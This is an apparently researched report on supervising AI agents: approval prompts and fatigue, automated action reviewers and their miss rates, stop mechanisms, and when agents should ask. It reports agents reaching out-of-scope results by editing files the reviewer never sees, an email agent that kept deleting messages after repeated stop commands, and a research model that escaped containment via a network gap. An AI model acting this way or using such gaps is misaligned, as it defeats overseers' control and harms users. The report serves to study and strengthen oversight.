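The studies differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most. Yan's participants read descriptions in everyday language and had nothing to do except supervise. Hossain and colleagues' sessions lasted about 20 minutes, which gave fatigue little time to set in. How often requests are bad probably matters too. When half of all requests are bad, people soon learn to look for them, but the accounts agent gets only one action in a hundred wrong. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and recommend that later studies vary how common violations are.

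Evidence from real work also suggests that people approve a larger share of agents' actions as they review more of them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people reviewing code changes that agents had proposed. Their approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The typical change stayed about the same size, and approval of changes by human programmers fell over the same period, so neither smaller changes nor general leniency explains the rise.

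This could still be justified trust. Reviewers may have learned which tasks to give the agent, or which of its mistakes to look for. The date of a review mattered little compared with the reviewer's experience, which is evidence against the idea that the agents simply got better. But as with Claude Code's 97%, nobody knew how many of the approved changes were bad, so the data can't show whether reviewers were tired or had learned to work well with the agent.

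### Careful about code, less careful about actions

Programmers who check an agent's finished code closely may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Overall, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) said this, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

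Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at their requests, so approval prompts may be a weaker check on the agents that do more on their own.

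Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to give quick approval to four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Hossain and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since people refused more unsafe requests when the prompt gave them more information. The survey alone can't establish that inspecting diffs makes people pay closer attention, because people who inspect them may just be more careful in general.

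The survey also relies on developers' own reports, and approving a familiar, harmless action at a glance can be sensible. It shows that developers who review code carefully do not always take the same care when approving actions, but it does not show how many bad actions got through.

### The accounts inbox: 200, 50 or ten prompts a day

The firm can require approval for all 200 of the agent's daily actions, for the 50 that are hard or impossible to reverse, or only for the 10 that are irreversible. The calculation below uses rates from the experiments. Applying them to a bookkeeper is an assumption, since nobody has measured a bookkeeper supervising such an agent.

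Suppose the two bad actions a day are equally likely to be any of the 200. On average, the 50 riskier actions then include one bad action every two days, and the ten irreversible ones include one every ten days.

The pessimistic estimate uses Hossain and colleagues' 16.3 seconds for a short description and Anthropic's refusal rates, taken as 17% for the first 50 prompts of the day and 5% after that. Over 200 prompts in a day, the refusal rate averages 8%. The optimistic estimate uses the consequence prompt, with 33.2 seconds and a 75.8% refusal rate, and leaves out fatigue.

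| Actions that need approval | Bad actions among them per day | Pessimistic: time, catches per day | Optimistic: time, catches per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 2 | 54 min, 0.16 | 1 h 51 min, 1.52 |
| Riskier 50 | 0.5 | 14 min, 0.09 | 28 min, 0.38 |
| Irreversible 10 | 0.1 | 3 min, 0.02 | 6 min, 0.08 |

In the pessimistic case, a bookkeeper who answers all 200 prompts spends nearly an hour a day and catches a bad action about once every six working days. A bookkeeper who answers only 50 spends a quarter of that time and catches one about every 12 working days. The other 150 prompts take 40 minutes a day and catch fewer than one extra bad action every ten working days, because by then the bookkeeper is hardly reading.

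Good prompts for 50 actions look better than poor prompts for all 200, because the bookkeeper would catch more than twice as many bad requests in about half the time. This comparison depends heavily on the assumed catch rates. The rate for the consequence prompt comes from people who made 12 decisions, half of them about bad requests, and it could be much lower for someone answering a fortieth prompt on a day with few bad requests. However, the bookkeeper's prompts would be spread over eight hours, which may be less tiring than a coding session.

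People who saw the consequence prompt also wrongly refused about 14% of legitimate requests. At that rate, the bookkeeper would turn down 28 legitimate actions a day if every action needed approval, seven if only the riskier 50 did, and one or two if only the last ten did.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who tires and found a similar pattern. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when every action needed approval, 31% when only payments of certain amounts or to new payees did, and 62% when nothing did. Which of the first two rates is lower depends on how fast the researchers assumed people tire. Most of the successful attacks in the second case came from actions that no longer needed approval, so asking less often helps only if the remaining prompts cover the actions that matter.

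Counting catches also gives a misfiled invoice the same weight as a $20,000 transfer. If the firm mainly fears losing money, ten prompts a day seem worthwhile because they cover every payment. But the fraud may begin with an action other than a payment. In the forged email case, the change of bank details is only partly reversible and wouldn't trigger a prompt. The four o'clock payment would, but it would look normal, with the usual supplier and amount, unless the prompt stated that the account had changed that day.

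## Having a second model review actions

People who have stopped reading approval prompts provide little protection, so several developers have handed most of those decisions to an automated reviewer. This is a second model that checks each proposed action at the point where an approval prompt would appear, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person.

Many programmers now have a second model reviewing their agent's actions unless they turn it off. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026, and announced in October that most of its apps would follow. According to Anthropic's documentation, by late November auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, except in organizations that use the company's settings for American health-privacy law. Cursor, a rival coding tool, also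 turns on its own reviewer for new users.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode applies fixed rules before it consults a model.

1. The harness applies the user's own standing rules, except for "allow" rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, run without review. A few protected files are exceptions, and the harness asks the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the folder.
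3. The reviewer judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the reviewer blocks an action, the harness tells the agent why, usually by naming the rule it broke.

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this is because an agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. The reviewer did worse on a test of overreach when Anthropic included the explanations and tool results. When Anthropic left out both of these and the user's messages, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

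A similar reviewer in the accounts inbox would see only the bookkeeper's instructions and a proposed change to a supplier's bank details. The forger couldn't influence it directly because it would never read the forged email, but it also couldn't see that the email came from an unfamiliar address.

The review has two stages. A quick one answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower one reasons about whatever the quick one flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

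In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

The long default list of blocked actions includes sending confidential data outside trusted systems, permanently destroying files that existed before the session, changing live systems, granting access rights and disabling tests that guard security. Users can lift most of these blocks by naming the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Users can't lift the block on leaking data.

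Users can also set limits in conversation, for instance by typing "don't push". The reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation at each check, so a limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Important limits are therefore safer in a "never" rule.

### After a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. The user gets a notification and can approve the action so that the agent may retry it. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and ordinary approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action.

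In an unattended run, there may be nobody to prompt. Anthropic originally ended such a run after repeated blocks, but according to the November documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. The action also doesn't run if the reviewer doesn't return a verdict.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. This saves the user time, but it removes a check when agents are most likely to guess wrong.

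### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on its sandbox. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review, and the reviewer judges only requests to go beyond it. The table compares Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 with OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as it stood in May 2026. Codex may have changed since.

| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
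| Runs without review | Reading, and edits in the project folder | Anything inside the sandbox |
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages, project instructions, agent's actions | User's messages, agent's messages and actions, tool results; it can also look things up |
| After a block | Agent learns which rule it broke and looks for another way | Agent gets the reasons and must find a materially safer way or ask the user |
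| After repeated blocks | Three in a row or 20 in a session bring back prompts | Three in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, stop the agent's current turn |

Codex's design has the opposite strength and weakness in the forged email case. Its reviewer could notice the unfamiliar address, but it would also read the forger's text.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person. Under manual approval, people would have had to answer all 720 requests.

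In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificially created cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The second figure shows that the reviewer seldom blocks actions users approve, but it is weak evidence of good judgement, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and can't be relied on to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

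Cursor's reviewer can open files before deciding whether to block an action, since a command to run a script is only as safe as the script. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption.

### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic's evidence for auto mode includes an experiment with 1,053 testers, a commissioned prompt-injection evaluation, and data from real use. For the real-use data, it took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database.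 Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These are real users doing real work, which the tester experiment lacked. But the comparison can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

The rates cover only flagged sessions, and the two modes may differ in how often sessions get flagged. As an invented example, suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. At the reported rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers needed to rule this out.

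Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Some choose manual review because the work is dangerous. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode to check each step by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review works better. Other differences could make manual sessions look safer. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, so an auto mode session may give the agent more chances to do harm.

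Another problem is that the grader looked for harm that users hadn't asked for, which is close to what the reviewer tries to block. If both models mistake a vague request for consent, the grader will miss many of the actions the reviewer let through, and auto mode will look safer than it is. Anthropic could have avoided most of these problems by giving auto mode to a random half of users first and having people grade a sample of all sessions.

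Anthropic also reports that adversarial testing with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, led to changes that cut the reviewer's miss rate on those tests from 12% to 7%.

### Independent tests on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first independent evaluation of auto mode. It introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine technical jobs, such as deleting old files or code branches. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves the exact targets or the level of risk open. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and many of them went beyond what the hidden answer key permitted. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those out-of-scope actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

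Part of the problem was that 36.8% of changes never reached the reviewer, because the agent made them by editing files in the project folder. For example, when the usual deletion command was unavailable, the agent edited the file that recorded which items existed. Among the actions the reviewer did judge, it missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues chose much harder cases than Anthropic did, so they don't think their results contradict Anthropic's 17%.

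In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of three products on the same requests. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%), and the reviewer in Qwen Code, an open-source agent, approved 28 of 35 (80%). These rates can't be used to rank the products because each reviewer judged a different agent's actions. None of the reviewers was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than a legitimate one.

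The reviewers' main problem was a lack of information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read, such as one that lets users delete only their own files. Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request saying which targets were allowed, then had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request → scope stated | Legitimate actions blocked: original request → scope stated |
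|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Claude Code's starting figure is higher than its original 54% because the reviewer's verdicts on the same actions varied. It missed 13, 10 and 16 actions in three reviews of the same 24.

Stating the scope helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents repeated the jobs with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, and a busy user's instructions won't always be.

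Some errors remained even with clear rules. An agent may cancel a computing job by giving only its number, and a reviewer that can't see earlier results can't tell whose job it is. Yang and colleagues ran a common test procedure with nine models and found that, once the scope was clear, showing the reviewer those results cut missed cancellations from 60% to 4%. This is a real drawback of Anthropic's decision to hide tool results from its reviewer, though the test didn't measure how well hiding them protects against hostile text. Codex's reviewer made a different mistake. In one run, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorization and medium for risk, and approved 16 of them anyway.

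How a reviewer would compare with the bookkeeper therefore depends on the requests the reviewer receives. The next table applies the published rates to the accounts inbox, which has 50 riskier actions a day, or 250 in a five-day week, of which about 2.5 are bad. The rates come from other kinds of work, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Who checks | Bad actions caught per week | Good actions blocked per week |
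|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, at Anthropic's rates | 2.1 | 1 |
| Reviewer, at the rates Ji and colleagues found | 0.7 | 79 |
| Bookkeeper with good prompts and no fatigue | 1.9 | 35 |

### Is this still human control?

People who defend delegated review argue that the supervisor still sets the boundaries, and that fewer prompts leave more attention for each prompt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody can approve every action of an agent on a long task, so without delegation there may realistically be no review at all. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) adds that once people are past their limit, extra prompts use up the attention they will need for a dangerous action.

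There is some evidence that users set boundaries. Vorwerck describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who forbid the most dangerous commands outright, and a manager at Garner Health who stops auto mode from approving messages to other people. But Anthropic selected these customers to promote the product. Users who accept the default settings leave Anthropic to set the boundaries. Turan wants people to choose what to delegate, category by category, with data in front of them and the right to change their minds. Auto mode is easy to switch off, but people who are switched to it by default have made little choice about what to delegate.

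The claim about attention has weaker support. Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, which suggests that showing people fewer prompts should help. In Yan's experiment, however, people with an automated reviewer answered fewer prompts but blocked no more overreach than people who answered all 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. But the reviewer had referred every act of overreach to the user, so a reviewer can flag the right actions and still prevent little overreach if the user approves them. Auto mode avoids this by blocking first, but it leaves even less of the decision to the user.

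Critics object that a supervisor can't control decisions they never see. In OpenAI's snapshot, 713 actions crossed the sandbox boundary without anyone looking at them. A log doesn't help with irreversible actions, because people can only read it afterward.

Users also get lopsided feedback. They hear about the actions the reviewer blocks but not about the bad ones it allows, so they can easily learn that it is too strict but almost never that it is too lax. Claude Code may strengthen this tendency by offering, after several blocks, to help users describe their trusted systems if they haven't yet, which usually leads to fewer blocks.

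Another objection is that the reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. Yang and colleagues' results support this, but suggest that using a different model is not enough to fix it. Nine models tested with the same procedure, including ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, missed between 29% and 87% of the same set of out-of-scope actions when the requests were vague. The shared blind spot was more a lack of information than a similar way of thinking. A user who knew the unwritten rule could have caught those actions, but only by reading the prompts, and Yang and colleagues didn't test whether people would.

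The worry about responsibility rests on legal and philosophical argument, with little measurement so far. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a legal analysis in which Fink warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures they couldn't realistically prevent. This can easily happen when a model does the reviewing. If the reviewer approves a fraudulent $6,400 payment, the developer can point to its warning that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, and the bookkeeper can truthfully say that no prompt appeared. The Gusto engineer accepts responsibility: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That is fair to someone who understands the tool and chose when to use it, but much less fair to a bookkeeper who inherited its default settings. To meet the tracing condition for meaningful human control, the firm would need someone who knows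 what the reviewer can't see and accepts that they will answer for it.

A firm can delegate only some decisions to the reviewer. Both *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would have a person decide on the most consequential actions and leave low-risk ones to software. In the accounts inbox, the reviewer could check changes to postal addresses and messages to existing contacts, while "ask" rules send payments and changes of bank details to the bookkeeper. The firm would also need to write down what the bookkeeper knows but has never told the agent, such as which suppliers never change their bank details by email.

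## Watching, interrupting and taking over while the agent works

Approval prompts and automated reviewers judge one action at a time, and some bad actions get past both. Other actions look wrong only as part of a series, such as a tenth email to the same supplier in an hour. A supervisor who notices either problem can interrupt the agent before it does more damage.

To interrupt the agent well, the bookkeeper has to notice the problem, pause the agent, work out what it has done so far, correct it or take over, and then hand the task back. Even a bookkeeper who pauses the agent within seconds might pay an invoice twice if they misread what it has already done.

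### From noticing to handing back

Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research prototype, has features for each of these steps. It helps the user notice problems by showing the agent's written updates beside a live view of its browser, and it animates browser actions so the user can see what the agent is about to do. A progress bar tracks the plan, and the interface folds away the details of finished steps to keep the screen readable. One of the 12 people who tested the prototype told Mozannar and colleagues that the visual display made it easier to see when the agent was repeating itself. Three found the written reasoning too long, and one wanted a two- or three-word explanation beside the cursor.

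A long running time can also be a sign that an agent is failing. On a set of tasks on live websites, Magentic-UI took a median of 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed. The failed runs probably took longer because the agent was trying several approaches. Software could alert the user when a task runs well past its usual time, though that wouldn't catch an agent that quickly does the wrong thing.

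The user can pause the work at any point and resume it by sending a message. The system regularly saves the state of the session so the agent can continue from there. However, things outside the session can change during a pause. For example, a shop may sell its last item or a bank's website may log the agent out.

Users have to understand where a task stands before they change anything. Four testers found this easy when they came back to a running task. One of them read the summary first and opened the details only when lost. Two others struggled, and one of these said it was hard to go back after missing the moment when something happened. Two testers suggested a short summary of each task's current state. In the accounts inbox, a good summary would separate what the agent has done from what it will do next, and the bookkeeper would see at once that nothing has left the firm. It might read,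 "Archived 14 of 22 duplicate invoices. Sent nothing. Next: archive invoice 1182."

The user can then correct the agent with a message, change the remaining steps, or take over by clicking in the agent's browser. Eight testers stepped in because the agent was slow, and seven because it seemed to be making a mistake. For example, it looked for hotels on a blog when the tester expected it to use a travel agency's site. Others took over because they wanted to make a decision themselves or type in private information. Four asked for a way to go back to a completed step, change it and rerun the task from there, which would help most with mistakes that happened while they weren't watching. Going back would work for a hotel search but not for an email the agent had already sent.

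While the user is in control, the interface reminds them to tell the agent about any changes. The agent can see the web page as the user left it, but the page may not show everything that matters. Suppose the bookkeeper pauses the accounts agent, pays an urgent invoice through the bank's own app and then hands the task back. If the bookkeeper forgets to mention the payment, the agent may pay the invoice again. A firm shouldn't depend on a busy person's memory to prevent this. The agent could reread the list of payments before continuing, and the harness could refuse a second payment for the same invoice.

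### An agent that kept deleting emails

Pausing an agent can be much harder outside a prototype. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher and a director at Meta AI, had an agent that deleted messages from a real inbox despite an instruction to confirm first. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program running on a Mac mini, and Yue was messaging it from a phone. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's February 2026 posts about the incident and describes the accompanying screenshot.

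Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to," but it started deleting them. Yue asked what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes Yue telling the agent that it stopped only after "I killed all the processes on the host," meaning the programs running on that computer.

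Yue traced the problem to compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation to make room for more text. The same request had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait. Trials on the small inbox would not have revealed the fault unless one produced enough text to trigger compaction.

Compaction explains why the agent started deleting without permission, but not why it continued after several new messages. Yue's posts don't make the reason clear. The messages may have waited in a queue while the agent worked, or the model may have read them and carried on. One of the agent's commands also included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. If that command was a loop, it could have kept deleting emails without the model deciding anything further, so even an obedient model might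 not have stopped the deletions in time.

The agent later apologized and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but compaction could erase that promise just as it had erased the instruction.

### What a dependable stop requires

A dependable stop has to act outside the model, as ending the processes on Yue's Mac mini did. The supervisor also has to be able to reach it, which Yue couldn't do from a phone. If the agent has its own credential for the mailbox, cancelling that credential would also make further deletions fail, wherever the agent is running.

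Stopping the agent also has to stop work it has already started or queued. Suppose the accounts agent has scheduled a payment with the bank for four o'clock, and the bookkeeper stops the agent at ten to four. The payment still goes out, because the bank no longer needs the agent to make it. A complete stop would cancel or hold scheduled payments, end running commands and halt any other agents the accounts agent had started. The harness can do this only if it keeps a list of those payments, commands and agents.

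Lastly, stopping the agent has to leave its work in a safe state. If the agent is merging two records for the same supplier, an instant halt could leave half the invoices under each record. The harness could let a short operation like this finish, or undo it, before halting. This takes time, so a bookkeeper who suspects fraud may prefer to cut the agent off at once and repair the records later. The firm should decide in advance which operations may finish after a stop.

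OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a much faster stop for the company's own research, a central system that tracks the jobs running its models for training, evaluation and other research. The company says the system ends a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the software that runs the model checks a job's permission each time the job requests more output, and rejects the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects every request until the system works again.

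This is an example of a stop outside the model, because the model has no part in the decision. A similar system would have prevented Yue's agent from issuing new commands, but it might not have ended a loop that was already deleting emails, since a running command doesn't need more output from the model. OpenAI uses Control Room for research and has separate arrangements for taking its public products offline.

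The 35 seconds also start only when a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. An incident on September 20, 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, shows how long the other stages can take. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model found a gap in its training environment's network restrictions and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

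A faster halt would have removed most of that delay, but not the time it took to notice. In August, OpenAI was aiming to issue alerts within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In Mozannar and colleagues' tests, successive events in an agent's work were typically about five seconds apart. At that pace, an agent gets through about seven events in 35 seconds and 360 in half an hour.

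A firm can test its stop button before an emergency. The bookkeeper could give the agent a long, harmless job, such as relabelling thousands of old emails, press stop from a phone, and count how many labels change afterwards. The job should be at least as large as the agent's real work, because Yue's agent worked well until the inbox got big.

### Several tasks at once

All of this depends on somebody watching the agent. One Magentic-UI tester said that constantly watching it "defeats the whole purpose," and five of the 12 testers wanted to run tasks in the background while doing something else.

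Many tasks are short enough to watch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how people use the company's agents, found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September to more than 45 minutes in early January.

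Magentic-UI lists the user's tasks in a side panel and puts a red dot beside any that need input. The testers ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Five found the dot clear and two found it confusing. One tester complained that switching between tasks was sometimes slow, which would be a serious problem for someone trying to stop a payment.

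A more basic limitation is that the dot appears only when the agent asks for something. An agent that is paying the wrong supplier without asking looks the same in the side panel as one that is doing well. Users therefore look at the tasks where an agent has asked for something, which may not be the ones going wrong. The panel could also mark tasks that have run unusually long, repeated the same action several times or reached an irreversible step.

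Without such marks, the user has to check each task in turn. If the bookkeeper has three agents and spends a minute on each, each agent works unwatched for two minutes between checks, or about 24 steps at one step every five seconds. With ten agents, the gap grows to nine minutes and 108 steps.

Some testers felt comfortable running agents in the background because of the prototype's safeguards, including one who said "it looks like a lot of safeguards have been implemented." As in Yan's experiment, a feeling of control is weak evidence of actual control.

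### When the agent should ask

A supervisor who isn't watching depends on the agent to ask for help at the right moments. Magentic-UI's lead model may ask for clarification or for help when stuck, but only after doing its best to finish the task with the other agents. The developers settled on this rule through informal testing. They point out that developers have no record of when an agent should interrupt that they could use to tune one.

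In principle, the agent should ask when a wrong guess would cost more, on average, than a question. If p is the probability that the guess is wrong, L the loss from a wrong guess and c the cost of asking, it should ask when

p × L > c

This assumes that the person knows the answer.

Suppose the accounts agent receives a $640 invoice headed "Hartley", and the firm has two suppliers with that name. The agent is 95% sure which one sent it. Suppose also that paying the wrong one would cost the firm about $60 in time spent recovering the money and apologizing, and that a question would cost $2 of the bookkeeper's time, including the time it takes to return to other work. Guessing would cost an average of $3 (0.05 × $60), so the agent should ask. It should guess only if it is more than about 96.7% sure, the point at which guessing also costs an average of $2.

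The calculation depends on how accurately the agent estimates its own uncertainty. If the agent estimates that it is right 99% of the time when the true figure is 95%, it will put the cost of guessing at 60 cents and skip the question. Guessing then costs the firm an average of $1 more on each such invoice than asking would.

The cost of asking also varies. If $1.50 of the $2 comes from the interruption and 50 cents from answering, four questions asked together cost $3.50, or about 88 cents each. Asking is then worthwhile even if the agent is 98% sure. But the agent shouldn't save up questions about the goal, because they quickly lose their value once work has begun. A question sent in the evening may also hold up the invoice until morning. The agent can often avoid both the interruption and the delay by setting that invoice aside and working on others until the bookkeeper is free.

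Anthropic's study used a model to classify why agents and people interrupted each other, across 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by users. These were the most common reasons.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
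| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An agent can't always decide whether to stop by weighing the downsides of stopping against those of guessing. If it needs a password, for example, it can't guess it, even if a wrong guess would do little harm. Almost a third of the users' interruptions supplied context or a correction, and in some of those cases the agent should presumably have asked first.

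Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The study predates auto mode, which discourages such questions, becoming the default.

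### A test with a simulated user

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether help from a user improves an agent's results on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that may require browsing the web, reading files or writing code. A second language model played the user, an approach based partly on Collaborative Gym, which also simulates people working with agents. This simulated user could comment on the plan, help when the agent got stuck, and give the final answer if the agent didn't produce one.

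| Setup | Correct answers | Asked for help during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | – |
| With a user running on a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% of tasks |
| With a user who had extra information | 51.9% | 10% of tasks |

The informed user had a human-written plan for solving each question. The agent asked this user for help in only one task in ten, and about once in each of those, yet its success rate rose by more than 20 percentage points. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light human feedback could improve results at a fraction of the cost of having people do the whole task.

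However, the informed user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29 of the 162. The setup with the informed user produced about 35 more correct answers than the agent did alone. If most of those 29 answers were right, much of the improvement came from the user answering in the agent's place. The user could easily do so, because the written plans often contained the correct answer. The researchers instructed the user not to give it away, but it still did so in 6% of the tasks the agent answered itself, or about eight more. In the worst case, answers the user supplied or revealed could account for the entire gain. That is unlikely, since the agent would probably have solved some of those questions alone, but the published figures can't rule it out.

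The 10% also understates how much the user was involved, because it leaves out comments on plans. Mozannar and colleagues argue that the test gives a lower bound on the value of human help, since real people can step in at any time without waiting for the agent to ask. But the test could overestimate the value of help in ordinary work, because people can also be busy, distracted or wrong, and they rarely have a written solution in front of them.

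The models are also old. The agent ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and the stronger user on a version of o4-mini from April 2025. By July 2025, the best autonomous system scored 80% on GAIA's separate set of test questions, well above Magentic-UI's score with the informed user on the set it was given. For questions like these, a better agent can improve accuracy more than a helpful user can. The result is less relevant to tasks such as the Hartley invoice, where the agent may lack a fact that only the bookkeeper knows.

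### Whether experienced users supervise better

Anthropic's study also compared Claude Code users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that effective oversight depends on people being able to intervene, and that requiring them to approve every action would create friction but not necessarily make anyone safer. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed by the figures, reporting that experienced users don't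 intervene much more often than new ones.

The increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% has several possible explanations. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some of the change may reflect people adjusting their settings. People who disliked the tool and gave up early are missing from the experienced group. Users also interrupt because the agent is slow or because they no longer need it, so not every interruption is a correction.

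Longer turns could hide a fall in supervision, because people can interrupt more turns while interrupting a smaller share of the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a June study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt from a novice set off about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. If those figures applied to the new and experienced users in the February study, new users would have interrupted once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. The comparison is rough, because the June study rated people's knowledge of the task and the February study counted their sessions with the tool.

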